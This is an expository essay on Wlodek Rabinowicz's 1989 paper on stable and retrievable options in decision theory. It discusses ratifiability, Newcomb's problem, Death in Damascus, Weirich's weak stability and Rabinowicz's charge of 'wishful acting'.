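# Rabinowicz's "Stable and Retrievable Options" and the problem of unstable choices

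## Choices that give evidence about their own results

*Stable and Retrievable Options* (1989), by Wlodek Rabinowicz, is a paper in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires should choose. It examines a requirement that several philosophers proposed in the 1980s, that a rational choice must still look best on the assumption that the agent will make it. Rabinowicz calls an option that meets this requirement "stable". Some decision problems have no stable option, so Paul Weirich had proposed a looser condition, weak stability. Rabinowicz argues that Weirich's proposal conflicts with the familiar principle that an agent should not choose an option if another has a better result whatever the world is like. A somewhat stricter condition avoids this conflict, but he thinks every stability requirement has other faults. He also considers a different property, retrievability.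 An option is retrievable, roughly, if the agent could switch to it from any alternative without expecting to lose by switching. He had already argued, in *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), that stability gives an agent no reason for or against an option.

### Influence and evidence

A decision problem consists of options, which are the acts open to the agent, and states, which are the ways the world might be that matter to the result. Each option has a result in each state. The agent does not know which state obtains, so the natural way to evaluate an option is to weight the value of its result in each state by a probability and add up the weighted values, but it is difficult to say which probabilities to use.

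The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. The reasoning goes wrong because studying makes passing more likely. This suggests that each state should be weighted by its probability given the option, such as the probability of passing given that he studies.

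That repair overcorrects in some cases, because a conditional probability reflects evidence as well as causal influence. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads. The result is evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the probability of heads on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second. An act can likewise be evidence of a state without causing it. If one underlying condition causes both a habit and a disease, having the habit is evidence that a person will get the disease, but giving up the habit will not prevent it.

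Causal decision theory counts only influence. One way to build this in, which Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, adopts, is to describe the states so that the agent cannot affect them and so that a state together with an act settles how good the result is. "I pass" is not a state of this kind for the student, since studying affects it. "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not" is closer to what the method needs. Once the states are of the right kind, plain probabilities can serve as the weights. Write pr(K) for the probability of a state K, and v(A, K) for the value of the result that option A has in K. The causal expected utility of A is then

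U(A) = Σ pr(K) × v(A, K),

where the sum runs over all the states. Evidential decision theory, the rival view, puts pr(K | A), the probability of the state given the act, in place of pr(K). The two theories agree when acts carry no evidence about states that they cannot influence.

### The test for stability

Even an agent who cares only about what his acts cause has a reason to consider what they are evidence for. When he decides on an act, he learns that he is about to do it. If the act is evidence of some state, his probabilities for the states change, and so do the causal expected utilities of all his options. An option that looked best while he was undecided may no longer look best once he has settled on it.

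To capture this, let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of option B on the assumption that the agent will choose option A:

U(B | A) = Σ pr(K | A) × v(B, K).

U(B | A) measures how well an agent who has decided to do A should expect B to turn out, given what his decision tells him about the world. The formula takes the result of B in each state and weights it by the probability of that state given that the agent chooses A. It does not measure the worth of doing both acts, or of doing A first and B afterwards.

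An option A is stable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B, so a tie does not disqualify A. Many authors instead say "ratifiable", a term Richard Jeffrey introduced, and Skyrms notes that "stability" is Rabinowicz's name for the same notion.

The test for stability evaluates both acts using the same beliefs, those the agent would have on learning that he was performing A. This matters because U(A | A) is the value that evidential decision theory assigns to A. An agent who compared U(A | A) with U(B | B) would therefore be following that theory and asking which act it would be better news to learn he was performing.

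The standard examples involve a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the payoffs before the agent acts. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, presents them in tables with a row for each option and a column for each forecast. He assumes that the agent knows the payoffs, is certain that the forecast is accurate, and cannot randomise. Choosing an option A therefore makes the agent certain that the predictor forecast A, so U(B | A) is the entry in B's row of the column for that forecast. The entry in A's row is the payoff the agent will receive if he chooses A, and the other entries in the column are what he would have received by choosing differently, given the same forecast. Option A is stable if no other entry in that column is higher than the one in A's row.

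### Death in Damascus

The best-known case without a stable option comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which also introduced causal decision theory. It retells an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) traces versions of the story back at least to the ninth century.

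Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death follows an appointment book, which is written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book correctly names the city where he will be at the stated time. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and neither choice can change the entry. Let escaping Death be worth 10 and meeting him 0.

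| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the man is going to stay in Damascus. Then the book names Damascus and the first column applies, where U(Damascus | Damascus) is 0 and U(Aleppo | Damascus) is 10, so Aleppo looks better. If he is going to Aleppo instead, the second column applies, where U(Aleppo | Aleppo) is 0 and U(Damascus | Aleppo) is 10, so Damascus looks better. Neither option is stable, because each city looks worse than the other once he has chosen it.

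Both options are unstable even if Death's book is fallible, as long as it is right more than half the time. Suppose it is right nine times in ten whichever city the man chooses. On the assumption that he stays in Damascus, staying has a causal expected utility of 1 and going to Aleppo has 9. On the assumption that he goes to Aleppo, these figures are swapped. The gap between the two utilities shrinks as the book's accuracy falls towards one half.

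Ignoring the evidence in the choice and maximising causal expected utility by the man's present beliefs does not help either. If he thinks it more likely that the book names Damascus, Aleppo has the higher expected utility. But as Armendt describes, once he expects to ride to Aleppo, that expectation is evidence that the book names Aleppo, and Damascus now has the higher expected utility. If he then inclines towards Damascus, Aleppo has the higher expected utility again. The rule favours one city at nearly every moment, but accepting that choice gives the man reason to prefer the other.

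### The Nice Demon

Skyrms's Nice Demon reverses the incentives. A demon has predicted whether the agent will choose A or B. If the prediction is correct, the agent receives 1 for choosing A or 2 for choosing B. Otherwise, he receives nothing.

| | Demon predicted A | Demon predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 2 |

If the agent is going to choose A, the demon has predicted A, and A yields 1 where B would yield 0. If he is going to choose B, the demon has predicted B, and B yields 2 where A would yield 0. Both options are therefore stable. Skyrms compares the situation to a game of pure coordination between the agent and the demon, in which each choice is the best reply to the demon's prediction of it.

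The agent's starting beliefs can still lead him to favour the smaller prize. In Skyrms's version he begins with a probability of 0.9 that the demon predicted A, so A has a causal expected utility of 0.9 and B only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A has the higher expected utility as long as the probability of that prediction exceeds two thirds. Yet the agent is also certain that the demon is right, so he knows that choosing B would leave him with 2 and choosing A with 1. These beliefs are consistent, because his 0.9 is also his probability that he will choose A, and if he does choose A, he is right that B would have given him nothing.

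### Newcomb's problem

In the third example, Newcomb's problem, only one option passes the test. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that the agent would take both.

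| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we treat the dollar amounts as utilities, taking one box is not stable. Assuming the agent takes one box, the opaque box contains $1,000,000, and he would get $1,001,000 by taking both. Taking both is stable, because if he does so, the opaque box is empty and he gets $1,000, whereas taking one box would get him nothing.

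The difference between the evidential and causal calculations is easier to see with an imperfect predictor. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the million is in the box with probability 9/10 if the agent takes one box, and 1/10 if he takes both. Evidential decision theory then gives one box an expected value of 900,000 and both boxes 101,000. The test for stability instead compares the two options using the same probabilities for each, those conditional on a single choice. Given that the agent takes one box, U(one | one) is 900,000 and U(both | one) is 901,000. Given that he takes both, U(one | both) is 100,000 and U(both | both) is 101,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 in each case.

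Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column, so it yields $1,000 more in any weighted average of the columns. No beliefs about the predictor could therefore make taking one box stable. More generally, an option cannot be stable if another option does better in every state.

Some philosophers will not count this result in the test's favour, because they think taking one box is rational, given that people who do so tend to leave with a million dollars. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even an agent who finds the million would have gained another $1,000 by taking both boxes. The test cannot settle this dispute, because it compares options with the forecast held fixed and so presupposes the causal theorists' view.

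### When no option is stable, or several are

The advice to choose a stable option is enough on its own to determine the choice in Newcomb's problem, where only one option is stable. In Death in Damascus no option is stable, and in the Nice Demon two are, so the advice does not determine a choice in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both cases as an open problem for any decision theory that takes account of the evidence an option provides.

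When no option is stable, the agent cannot meet the demand for stability, but he must still act. The man will be in one city or the other tomorrow. In the symmetrical version, it arguably makes no difference which he chooses, but the choice matters in Skyrms's Mean Demon case. There the agent loses 50 if the demon correctly predicted the first act, 100 if it correctly predicted the second, and nothing if the prediction was wrong. Again neither act is stable. Yet the agent is certain that he will lose twice as much by one act as by the other, and the demand for stability alone gives him no way to use that fact.

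One reply is that the man in Damascus should toss a coin. A toss between the cities has an expected utility of 5 whichever city the book names. If the book is equally likely to name either city given that he tosses, then each city also has an expected utility of 5, and the toss is stable. But this adds an option that the agent may not have. Skyrms points out that randomising might be penalised, or that Death might foresee that the agent will randomise, or even foresee the outcome. Armendt likewise warns against claiming to solve a decision problem by solving an altered one. The coin toss is therefore not a general solution, since it provides a stable option only when Death cannot penalise or predict it.

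In the Nice Demon both options are stable, but they are not equally good for the agent. Weirich judges that B is the rational choice, since the agent is certain to get 2 from it and only 1 from A. The obvious rule to add is to pick the option with the highest U(A | A), the payoff the agent expects if he chooses it. Applied to all the options, this rule selects one box in Newcomb's problem, where it compares 1,000,000 with 1,000. It gives B in the Nice Demon and both boxes in Newcomb's problem only if the agent first discards the unstable options. In Death in Damascus and the Mean Demon, he would then have no options left, because none is stable.

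## Views that require a choice to be stable

### Jeffrey's maxim

The demand for stability began as a repair to evidential decision theory. Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), partly to keep judgments about causes out of it. Newcomb's problem later convinced him that the theory can recommend an act merely because the act would be good news. In the second edition (1983), he added the maxim "Make ratifiable decisions". Sobel reports in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) that Jeffrey also worded the maxim as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

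The maxim depends on a distinction between deciding to do something and doing it. Rabinowicz (1985) explains in *Om ratifikationismen* that a decision is usually as good a sign of the state of the world as the act that follows it. Someone who has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem already has evidence that the million is there, and picking up the box adds no further evidence. If he compares his possible acts on the assumption that he has made a given decision, they differ only in their effects and no longer as evidence.

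Let dA be the proposition that the agent's final decision is to do A. When he evaluates an act B on that assumption, he gives each state K the weight P(K | B and dA). If the act gives no evidence about the state beyond what the decision gives, this weight equals P(K | dA), which is the same for every act. The decision to do A is ratifiable if no other act has a higher expected value than A under these weights. The agent must give a positive probability to deciding on one act and doing another, since otherwise the weights for the other acts are undefined.

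Jeffrey's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner takes his own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so Jeffrey's original theory values silence at about −1 and confessing at about −4, and recommends silence. But if a prisoner has decided to confess, the other has almost certainly confessed too, so he would serve four years by confessing and ten by staying silent. If he has decided to stay silent, the other is almost certainly silent too, so he would go free by confessing. Only the decision to confess is therefore ratifiable, and Jeffrey thought confessing was the right choice.

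The argument fails if the act still carries evidence after the decision. Bas van Fraassen suggested to Jeffrey that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision to confess would probably stop the other as well. A prisoner who decided to confess but ended up silent would then have evidence that the other was silent too. Silence again looks better, so the decision to confess is not ratifiable. Jeffrey conceded that his maxim gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but not all, and he restricted it to cases in which the act provides no further evidence once the decision is made.

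Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's slips are plausible and offers a more natural counterexample. A man in a cinema would like some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal advertisement flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if it influences him. Going would therefore be a strong sign that there is popcorn. If he has decided to stay in his seat, news that he was going after all would suggest that the advertisement had influenced him, so going looks better and the decision to stay is not ratifiable. The decision to go is ratifiable, because it already indicates that there is popcorn, and it would still do so if an accident kept him from reaching the lobby. Under Jeffrey's maxim, he should therefore go to the lobby, although he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

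Jeffrey later took a different approach, arguing in a chapter called *Decision* that Newcomb problems are badly posed as decision problems because they specify so much about the link between acts and states that they fix the probability of each act in advance.

### Harper's causal version

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, keeps Jeffrey's idea but gives it a causal form that does not require the possibility of deciding on one act and performing another. His ratifiable options are exactly the stable ones. He holds that the agent should choose the stable option with the highest causal expected utility, given the agent's present beliefs.

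This rule handles the popcorn problem. Going and staying are both stable, because there is almost certainly popcorn given that the man goes, and almost certainly none given that he stays. The second step then favours staying, since he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out.

Harper's first step can eliminate the option that looks best to an undecided agent. He defends this by arguing that committing to an unstable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational. If deliberation aims at a decision the agent can act on, it seems odd to recommend a decision that undermines its own justification.

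Skyrms gives a more formal argument. Suppose an agent is about to learn something, perhaps only by thinking further, and knows that he will then choose an act with the highest causal expected utility. He also knows how he would break any tie. Consider everything he might learn that would lead him to choose A. Since A is best given each of these possibilities, it is also best given only that one of them is true. For this agent, learning that one of them is true is the same as learning that he will choose A. So A is best on the assumption that he will choose it, which makes it stable. An agent who is certain of his own rationality in this sense must already be certain that he will choose a stable option.

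This gives stability a basis in causal decision theory itself, but only for agents who can have such self-knowledge. In the Mean Demon case no option is stable, so Skyrms concludes that no agent can meet the assumptions. The argument shows that a self-aware maximiser will choose a stable option when there is one, but not what to do when there is none.

### Letting chance decide

Harper's answer for Death in Damascus is to randomise. He assumes that Death can predict which chance device the man will use but not how it will turn out. Suppose the device keeps him in Damascus with probability p and sends him to Aleppo with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that, given this choice of device, Death's book names Damascus with probability p. With 10 for escaping and 0 for meeting Death,

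U(Damascus | device) = 10(1 − p)

U(Aleppo | device) = 10p.

The expected utility of using the device is the average of these two figures, weighted by p and 1 − p. If p is 0.6, staying in Damascus is worth 4, going to Aleppo is worth 6, and using the device is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Aleppo looks better than the device, so the device is not stable. One of the cities looks better than the device for every value of p except one half, where all three figures are 5. A fair coin is therefore the only stable choice. The man can expect 5 from using it, but 0 from choosing either city outright.

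Harper sees nothing suspicious in this need for a coin. He treats the problem as a zero-sum game against Death, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Many such games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, only if the players can randomise. Game theorists do not give up equilibrium for that reason, and Harper thinks the need to randomise is no more of a defect in the demand for stability. He adds that the man may not need an actual coin, because he is himself a chance device if his own reasoning leaves him evenly inclined towards the two cities.

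The coin toss is only weakly stable, however. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, points out that someone who settles on a strategy of this kind expects its alternatives to do equally well. Once the man has settled on the toss, he expects 5 from it and 5 from staying in Damascus, so he has no reason to toss the coin rather than stay. Yet if he settles on staying, Aleppo looks better. Gibbard finds this strange and suggests that a correct theory of rationality might instead allow any mixture of the two, including choosing either city for certain.

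The solution also depends on whether randomising itself affects the result or provides evidence about the state. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that a stable option always exists among a finite set of acts and their mixtures if two conditions hold. First, randomising must not itself make the result better or worse, so that the result of a mixture in each state is the weighted average of the results of its component acts. Second, a mixture must provide no evidence of its own, so that the probability of each state given the mixture is the corresponding average of its probabilities given those acts. The proof links each mixture to the mixtures that would be best on the assumption that the agent adopts it. A fixed-point theorem, of the sort used to show that games have equilibria, then guarantees that at least one mixture is linked to itself and is therefore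 stable.

Halpern gives an example in which the second condition fails. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he expects the agent not to take. If he expects the agent to randomise, he puts the money in the red box. Taking red is evidence that the money is in blue, and taking blue is evidence that it is in red. Randomising is also evidence that it is in red, so taking red outright then looks better than any mixture. No option is stable, even though randomising costs nothing.

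### The Shell Game and two objections to Harper

Weirich accepts that an agent should take account of what his choice indicates, but has two objections to Harper's rule. One is that it chooses among stable options using beliefs that are out of date as soon as the agent decides. In the Nice Demon case, where both options are stable, the rule recommends A and its prize of 1 if the agent thinks, just before he decides, that the demon very probably predicted A. Weirich objects that the decision itself reveals what the demon predicted. He thinks the agent should compare the options using the beliefs he would have after choosing each of them, which favours B and its prize of 2. He grants that A may be a plausible choice where thinking takes time, but he assumes an ideal agent whose thought is instantaneous.

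The other objection is that an agent may be unable to randomise, or may be penalised for it. Harper's rule then gives no advice in Death in Damascus, and it gives advice that seems wrong in Skyrms's Shell Game, where the agent chooses one of three shells and keeps the money under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money based on which shell he expects the agent to choose.

| | Predictor expects shell 1 | Predictor expects shell 2 | Predictor expects shell 3 |
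|---|---|---|---|
| Choose shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Choose shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only stable choice. If the agent chooses shell 2, there is $100 under shell 3, and if he chooses shell 3, there is $200 under shell 2. If he must make a stable choice, he therefore gets ten cents, when he could be sure of $20 by choosing shell 3. Harper himself notes that one of the other shells has a higher causal expected utility than shell 1 unless the agent is more than 99.86 per cent sure that the predictor expects shell 1.

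Randomising removes the difficulty. Suppose the agent chooses shell 2 with probability two thirds and shell 3 with probability one third, and the predictor expects each choice with the same probability. Shell 2 is then worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 200, or about $73, and so is shell 3, at 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 20. The mixture is stable and worth far more than ten cents. If the agent cannot randomise, Harper's rule selects shell 1.

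Harper calls cases without a stable option "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them. According to Weirich, Harper takes the same view of the Shell Game without randomising. Jeffrey guessed that only an agent with irrational beliefs or preferences could lack a ratifiable option, which Rabinowicz finds puzzling. The man in Damascus has good evidence about Death's methods and an ordinary wish to live, neither of which is obviously irrational. Halpern also sees nothing pathological in a charge for randomising, since randomising takes mental effort. The Shell Game is awkward to set aside on Harper's grounds too, because it does have a stable option, and the problem is that this option is poor.

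### Weirich's rule

Weirich's own rule keeps the comparison that stability depends on but changes what counts against an option. In the Shell Game, an agent who intends to choose shell 3 has reason to switch to shell 2, but if he then intends to choose shell 2, he has reason to switch back. Weirich argues that if the search for something better than an option leads back to that option, the search is futile by its own standard, and failing to be best should not disqualify the option.

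Rabinowicz makes this precise by defining a path of weak improvement. A path from B to A is a series of options that starts with B and ends with A, in which each later option looks at least as good as the one before it on the assumption that the agent chooses the one before. For example, a step from B to C is allowed if U(C | B) is at least as great as U(B | B). An option B opposes A if U(B | A) is greater than U(A | A) and there is no path from B back to A. Rabinowicz calls unopposed options weakly stable. Every stable option is unopposed, because no alternative looks better on the assumption that the agent chooses the stable option.

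Weirich holds that the agent should set aside every opposed option and then choose the remaining option with the highest U(A | A). He derives these two steps from two aims that he thinks a decision should serve. The first is to produce the best consequences in the circumstances that go with a choice. The second is to have the best life overall, counting those circumstances as well as the consequences. He gives priority to the first aim, so the second matters only among unopposed options.

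This order matters in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes looks better whichever choice the agent assumes he will make, so there is no path back to taking one box. He therefore discards taking one box before the second step, which would have favoured it.

Unlike the demand for stability, the rule always leaves the agent with something to choose if there are finitely many options. Weirich's proof starts from any option, A1. If A1 is unopposed, the proof is complete. Otherwise some A2 opposes it, so there is no path from A2 to A1. A1 therefore does not oppose A2, because to do so it would have to look better than A2 on the assumption that the agent chooses A2, and that would itself be a path from A2 to A1.

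Now suppose that a third option, A3, opposes A2. Then there is no path from A3 to A2. There is also no path from A3 to A1, because A2 looks better than A1 given A1, so the agent could extend any such path by one step to reach A2. Neither A1 nor A2 can therefore oppose A3. In the same way, each further opponent must be new to the series. If the set of options is finite, the series must end, and its last option is unopposed. Weirich's *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1988) presents the proposal at greater length, as a general method that does not require randomising to be freely available.

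In Death in Damascus there is a path from each city to the other, so both are unopposed. In the symmetrical version they also tie on U(A | A), and the man may choose either. Harper describes a variant in which staying in Damascus has a small advantage because the man could visit his mother. Neither city is stable here, but Weirich's rule selects Damascus, where the man at least gets the visit. In the Mean Demon case, the rule selects the act that loses 50 over the act that loses 100.

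In the Nice Demon case both options are unopposed, and Weirich's rule selects B, which seems right. The rule's answer is harder to accept in the popcorn problem, which has the same structure. Going and staying are both stable, and going has the higher U(A | A), since a man who goes will almost certainly find popcorn. Weirich's rule therefore implies that he should go to the lobby, even though he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn there. A reader who agrees with Sobel that he should stay in his seat has some reason to doubt Weirich's judgment about the Nice Demon and to think that Harper was right to use the agent's present beliefs.

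In the Shell Game all three shells are unopposed. On the assumption that the agent chooses them, shells 1, 2 and 3 are worth $0.10, $10 and $20 respectively, so the rule selects shell 3, even though shell 3 is unstable and shell 1 is stable. Weirich reports that Ellery Eells, in *Weirich on decision instability* (1985), describes a similar problem in which Eells's intuition goes against the principle. Weirich replies briefly that intuitions like those in the Shell Game support the principle in Eells's case too.

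That reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share the intuitions. The Shell Game is also a favourable example for Weirich, because the stable option pays almost nothing. His rule would still select shell 3 if shell 1 paid $19, but it is less obvious in that case that an extra dollar justifies a choice the agent will wish to change as soon as he has made it.

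## Rabinowicz's case against stability and his alternative

The dispute over the Shell Game rests on intuitions about a single case. Rabinowicz's more damaging objection to Weirich's rule is that it can recommend an option even when another has a better result in every state. The abstract of *Stable and Retrievable Options* describes this and the paper's other results in words. The formal definitions of moderate stability and retrievability below, and the accompanying tables and examples, are reconstructions that fit the abstract, and Rabinowicz's own versions may differ.

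### The conflict with dominance

Suppose an accurate predictor has forecast one of three options and set the payoffs as follows.

| | Predictor forecast A | Predictor forecast B | Predictor forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose B | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Choose C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

B pays 1 more than A in every column, so dominance rules out A, but Weirich's rule selects it. B does look better on the assumption that the agent chooses A, but B opposes A only if no path of weak improvement leads from B back to A. Such a path runs through C. On the assumption that the agent chooses B, C pays 2 and B only 1. On the assumption that he chooses C, A pays 1 and C pays nothing. A is therefore unopposed. B and C are unopposed too, and among unopposed options the rule selects the one that pays most when the predictor has forecast it, which is A, with 10.

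If C were not available, the agent would face a small Newcomb problem, where A corresponds to taking one box and B to taking both. Weirich's rule would then select B. Adding C makes the rule select A instead, even though C pays nothing to an agent who chooses it. It is hard to see why a poor third option should make it rational to choose A when B is certain to pay more.

Weirich allows paths to rescue an option because he thinks pursuing better consequences is futile if it leads back to where it began. But the steps on this path compare different pairs of options under different forecasts, and the agent never has beliefs along it that make A look as good as B. Weirich also holds that producing the best consequences takes priority over having the best life overall. Yet his view still favours A in this example, where only the aim of having the best life overall supports A over B.

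He could amend the rule so that the agent first removes any dominated option. That eliminates A, and the rule then selects B. But suppose we add a state that is extremely unlikely whatever the agent chooses, and in which A has a slightly better outcome than B. B no longer dominates A, so the amended rule selects A again, although the problem has barely changed.

### Moderate stability

Rabinowicz's repair replaces weak stability with a somewhat stronger condition, moderate stability. On the reading adopted here, an option A is moderately stable if every alternative B that looks better than A assuming the agent chooses A looks no better than A assuming he chooses B. In symbols, whenever U(B | A) > U(A | A), U(A | B) ≥ U(B | B).

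This condition replaces Weirich's paths of any length with a single step back. A stable option meets it trivially, since no alternative looks better. A moderately stable option is also weakly stable, because a single step counts as a path. This definition therefore has the logical relations that the abstract describes, though other definitions might also fit between stability and weak stability.

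It also respects dominance. If B has a better result than A in every state, B has the higher expected utility whatever probabilities the agent gives the states. B therefore looks better than A both on the assumption that he chooses A and on the assumption that he chooses B, so A fails. A still fails if there is a third option, or a very unlikely state in which A does slightly better.

In the example, only B is moderately stable. Assuming the agent chooses B, C looks better than B, but assuming he chooses C, B yields 2 and C yields nothing. An agent who follows this condition therefore gets 1, whereas Weirich's rule would have given him 10. Weirich cannot use this difference as a strong objection, since he accepts the same kind of loss when he recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

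A drawback of the stricter condition is that some problems have no moderately stable option. One example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who has predicted the agent's move and will make the same one.

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Play paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Play scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

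If the agent is going to play rock, paper would win. If he is going to play paper, rock would lose, so there is no step back from paper to rock, and rock is not moderately stable. The same is true of paper, which scissors would beat, and of scissors, which rock would beat. All three moves are weakly stable, because the steps lead from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

Weirich's proof that every finite problem has an unopposed option depends on these longer paths, so giving them up loses the guarantee. The agent could instead play each move with probability one third, which is a stable choice if randomising is free and the opponent cannot foresee its outcome. But Halpern points out that in the ordinary game, even a tiny charge for randomising destroys the equilibrium. Here too, the agent would do better to pick any move outright and avoid the charge. Moderate stability can therefore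 leave an agent who must act with no option he may choose, a weakness that led Weirich to reject full stability.

### "Wishful acting"

Rabinowicz thinks that moderate stability deals with dominance but not with a deeper fault in all the stability requirements. He calls following any of them a form of "wishful acting". A wishful thinker believes something because he would like it to be true. Similarly, an agent who insists on stability favours acts that would indicate circumstances in which those acts do well. The test for A uses the probabilities that the agent would have if he chose A, so A may pass because choosing it would indicate that circumstances are favourable to A, even though choosing it does not make them favourable.

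This fault is subtler than the one causal decision theorists find in evidential decision theory. The stability test does compare all the acts using the same beliefs, but Rabinowicz objects to which beliefs it uses. He had already raised this objection against Jeffrey's maxim in 1985, with an example about two travellers.

X and Y want to meet. Each has reached a crossroads and can go left, straight on or right. They will meet only if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a high toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. X values the results as follows, and Y's values are analogous.

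| | Y goes left | Y goes straight on | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y cannot communicate, wait for each other or leave the choice to chance. They are psychological twins, and in similar situations in the past they have nearly always gone the same way, usually left. X therefore thinks Y will probably go left. He also takes his own decision as a sign of Y's, so whichever direction he decides on, he thinks the probability that Y will go the same way is above 0.8.

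Suppose that, before deciding, X gives a probability of 0.7 to Y's going left, 0.1 to Y's going straight on and 0.2 to Y's going right. Going right then has an expected utility of 0.7 for X, going left 0.3 and going straight on −0.4. X should therefore go right, according to what Rabinowicz calls the restricted Savage principle, after the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, an agent who is sure that he cannot influence the states weights them by his present probabilities, which in this case amounts to maximising causal expected utility.

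Under Jeffrey's maxim, X should go straight on, because that is the only ratifiable decision. If X has decided to go straight on, Y is very likely to do so as well. Given those beliefs, going straight on is worth more than 0.3, going left less than 0.3, and going right less than 0.2. If X has decided to go right, Y is probably going right too, so X would do better to go left. If X has decided to go left, he would do better to go right.

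A defender of Jeffrey might object that if both travellers follow Savage's principle, they both go right and miss each other, whereas they would at least meet if they both paid the toll. Rabinowicz replies that following Jeffrey's own maxim can also leave both people worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where both prisoners confess although both would be better off silent. He adds that this can happen even when people want the same thing. Suppose two people must each choose one of three acts without communicating, and neither's choice is evidence of the other's. They receive 10 each if they both choose the first act or both choose the third, 9 each if they both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. If each thinks the other will most probably choose the second act, they will both choose it under either principle and receive 9 each, although they could have received 10.

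The other objection is closer to the idea behind stability. Once X has decided to go right, he will have good reason to believe that Y is going right too, and his decision will look like a mistake. Perhaps he should therefore choose on the basis of the beliefs he would have after deciding. Rabinowicz answers on Savage's behalf that X now believes that Y will go left and is certain that nothing he decides can change this. X therefore now thinks that the belief he would acquire by deciding to go right would be justified but false, and Rabinowicz asks why he should base his choice on it.

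That reply is strong if X can safely base his choice on his present beliefs, but he may not be able to. He expects Y to go left partly because Y is his twin, and that expectation goes together with expecting to go left himself. Once he sees that Savage's principle tells him to go right and that he is likely to follow it, he has less reason to think that Y will go left. In 1985 Rabinowicz said that he had no conclusive argument for either principle, only a defence of Savage's in this example.

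In *Ratificationism without Ratification*, the longer English version of the 1985 essay, Rabinowicz still suggested that stability gave an agent at least some reason to act, though not a decisive one. Someone with this view could agree that X should go right and still count the instability of that choice as a drawback. By 1988 he had given up the view, and he wrote in *Ratifiability and stability* that such considerations are, "in a sense, irrelevant". With the charge of wishful acting in the 1989 paper, he extended this opposition to the weaker requirements. If an agent has no reason to want full stability, it is unclear why he should want a weaker form of it.

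### Two acts with the same results

Rabinowicz also argues that every stability requirement conflicts with a principle he calls "indifference", which is closely related to dominance. According to this principle, if two acts have the same result in every state, neither is more choiceworthy than the other.

The conflict can arise from a trivial difference between two acts. Suppose a prize worth 1 is in either a wooden box or a tin box, and the agent may open only one. He can open the wooden box with his left hand or his right. An accurate predictor put the prize in the wooden box if he expected the agent to open that box with his left hand, and in the tin box otherwise.

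| | Prize in the wooden box | Prize in the tin box |
|---|---|---|
| Open the wooden box, left hand | 1 | 0 |
| Open the wooden box, right hand | 1 | 0 |
| Open the tin box | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are identical, so by the condition of indifference it cannot matter which hand the agent uses to open the wooden box. But if he opens it with his left hand, the prize is inside and no alternative would do better, so this option is stable. If he opens it with his right hand, the prize is in the tin box, and opening that box would have been better. Opening the tin box is stable, and once the agent assumes that he will do so, both ways of opening the wooden box look worse, so no path leads back to them. Opening the wooden box with the right hand is therefore not stable, moderately stable or even weakly stable, while opening it with the left hand is all three.

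Preferring the left hand for this reason is a clear example of wishful acting. The agent knows that the prize is already in one box or the other and that his choice of hand cannot change which. The only thing in favour of using the left hand is what using it would indicate.

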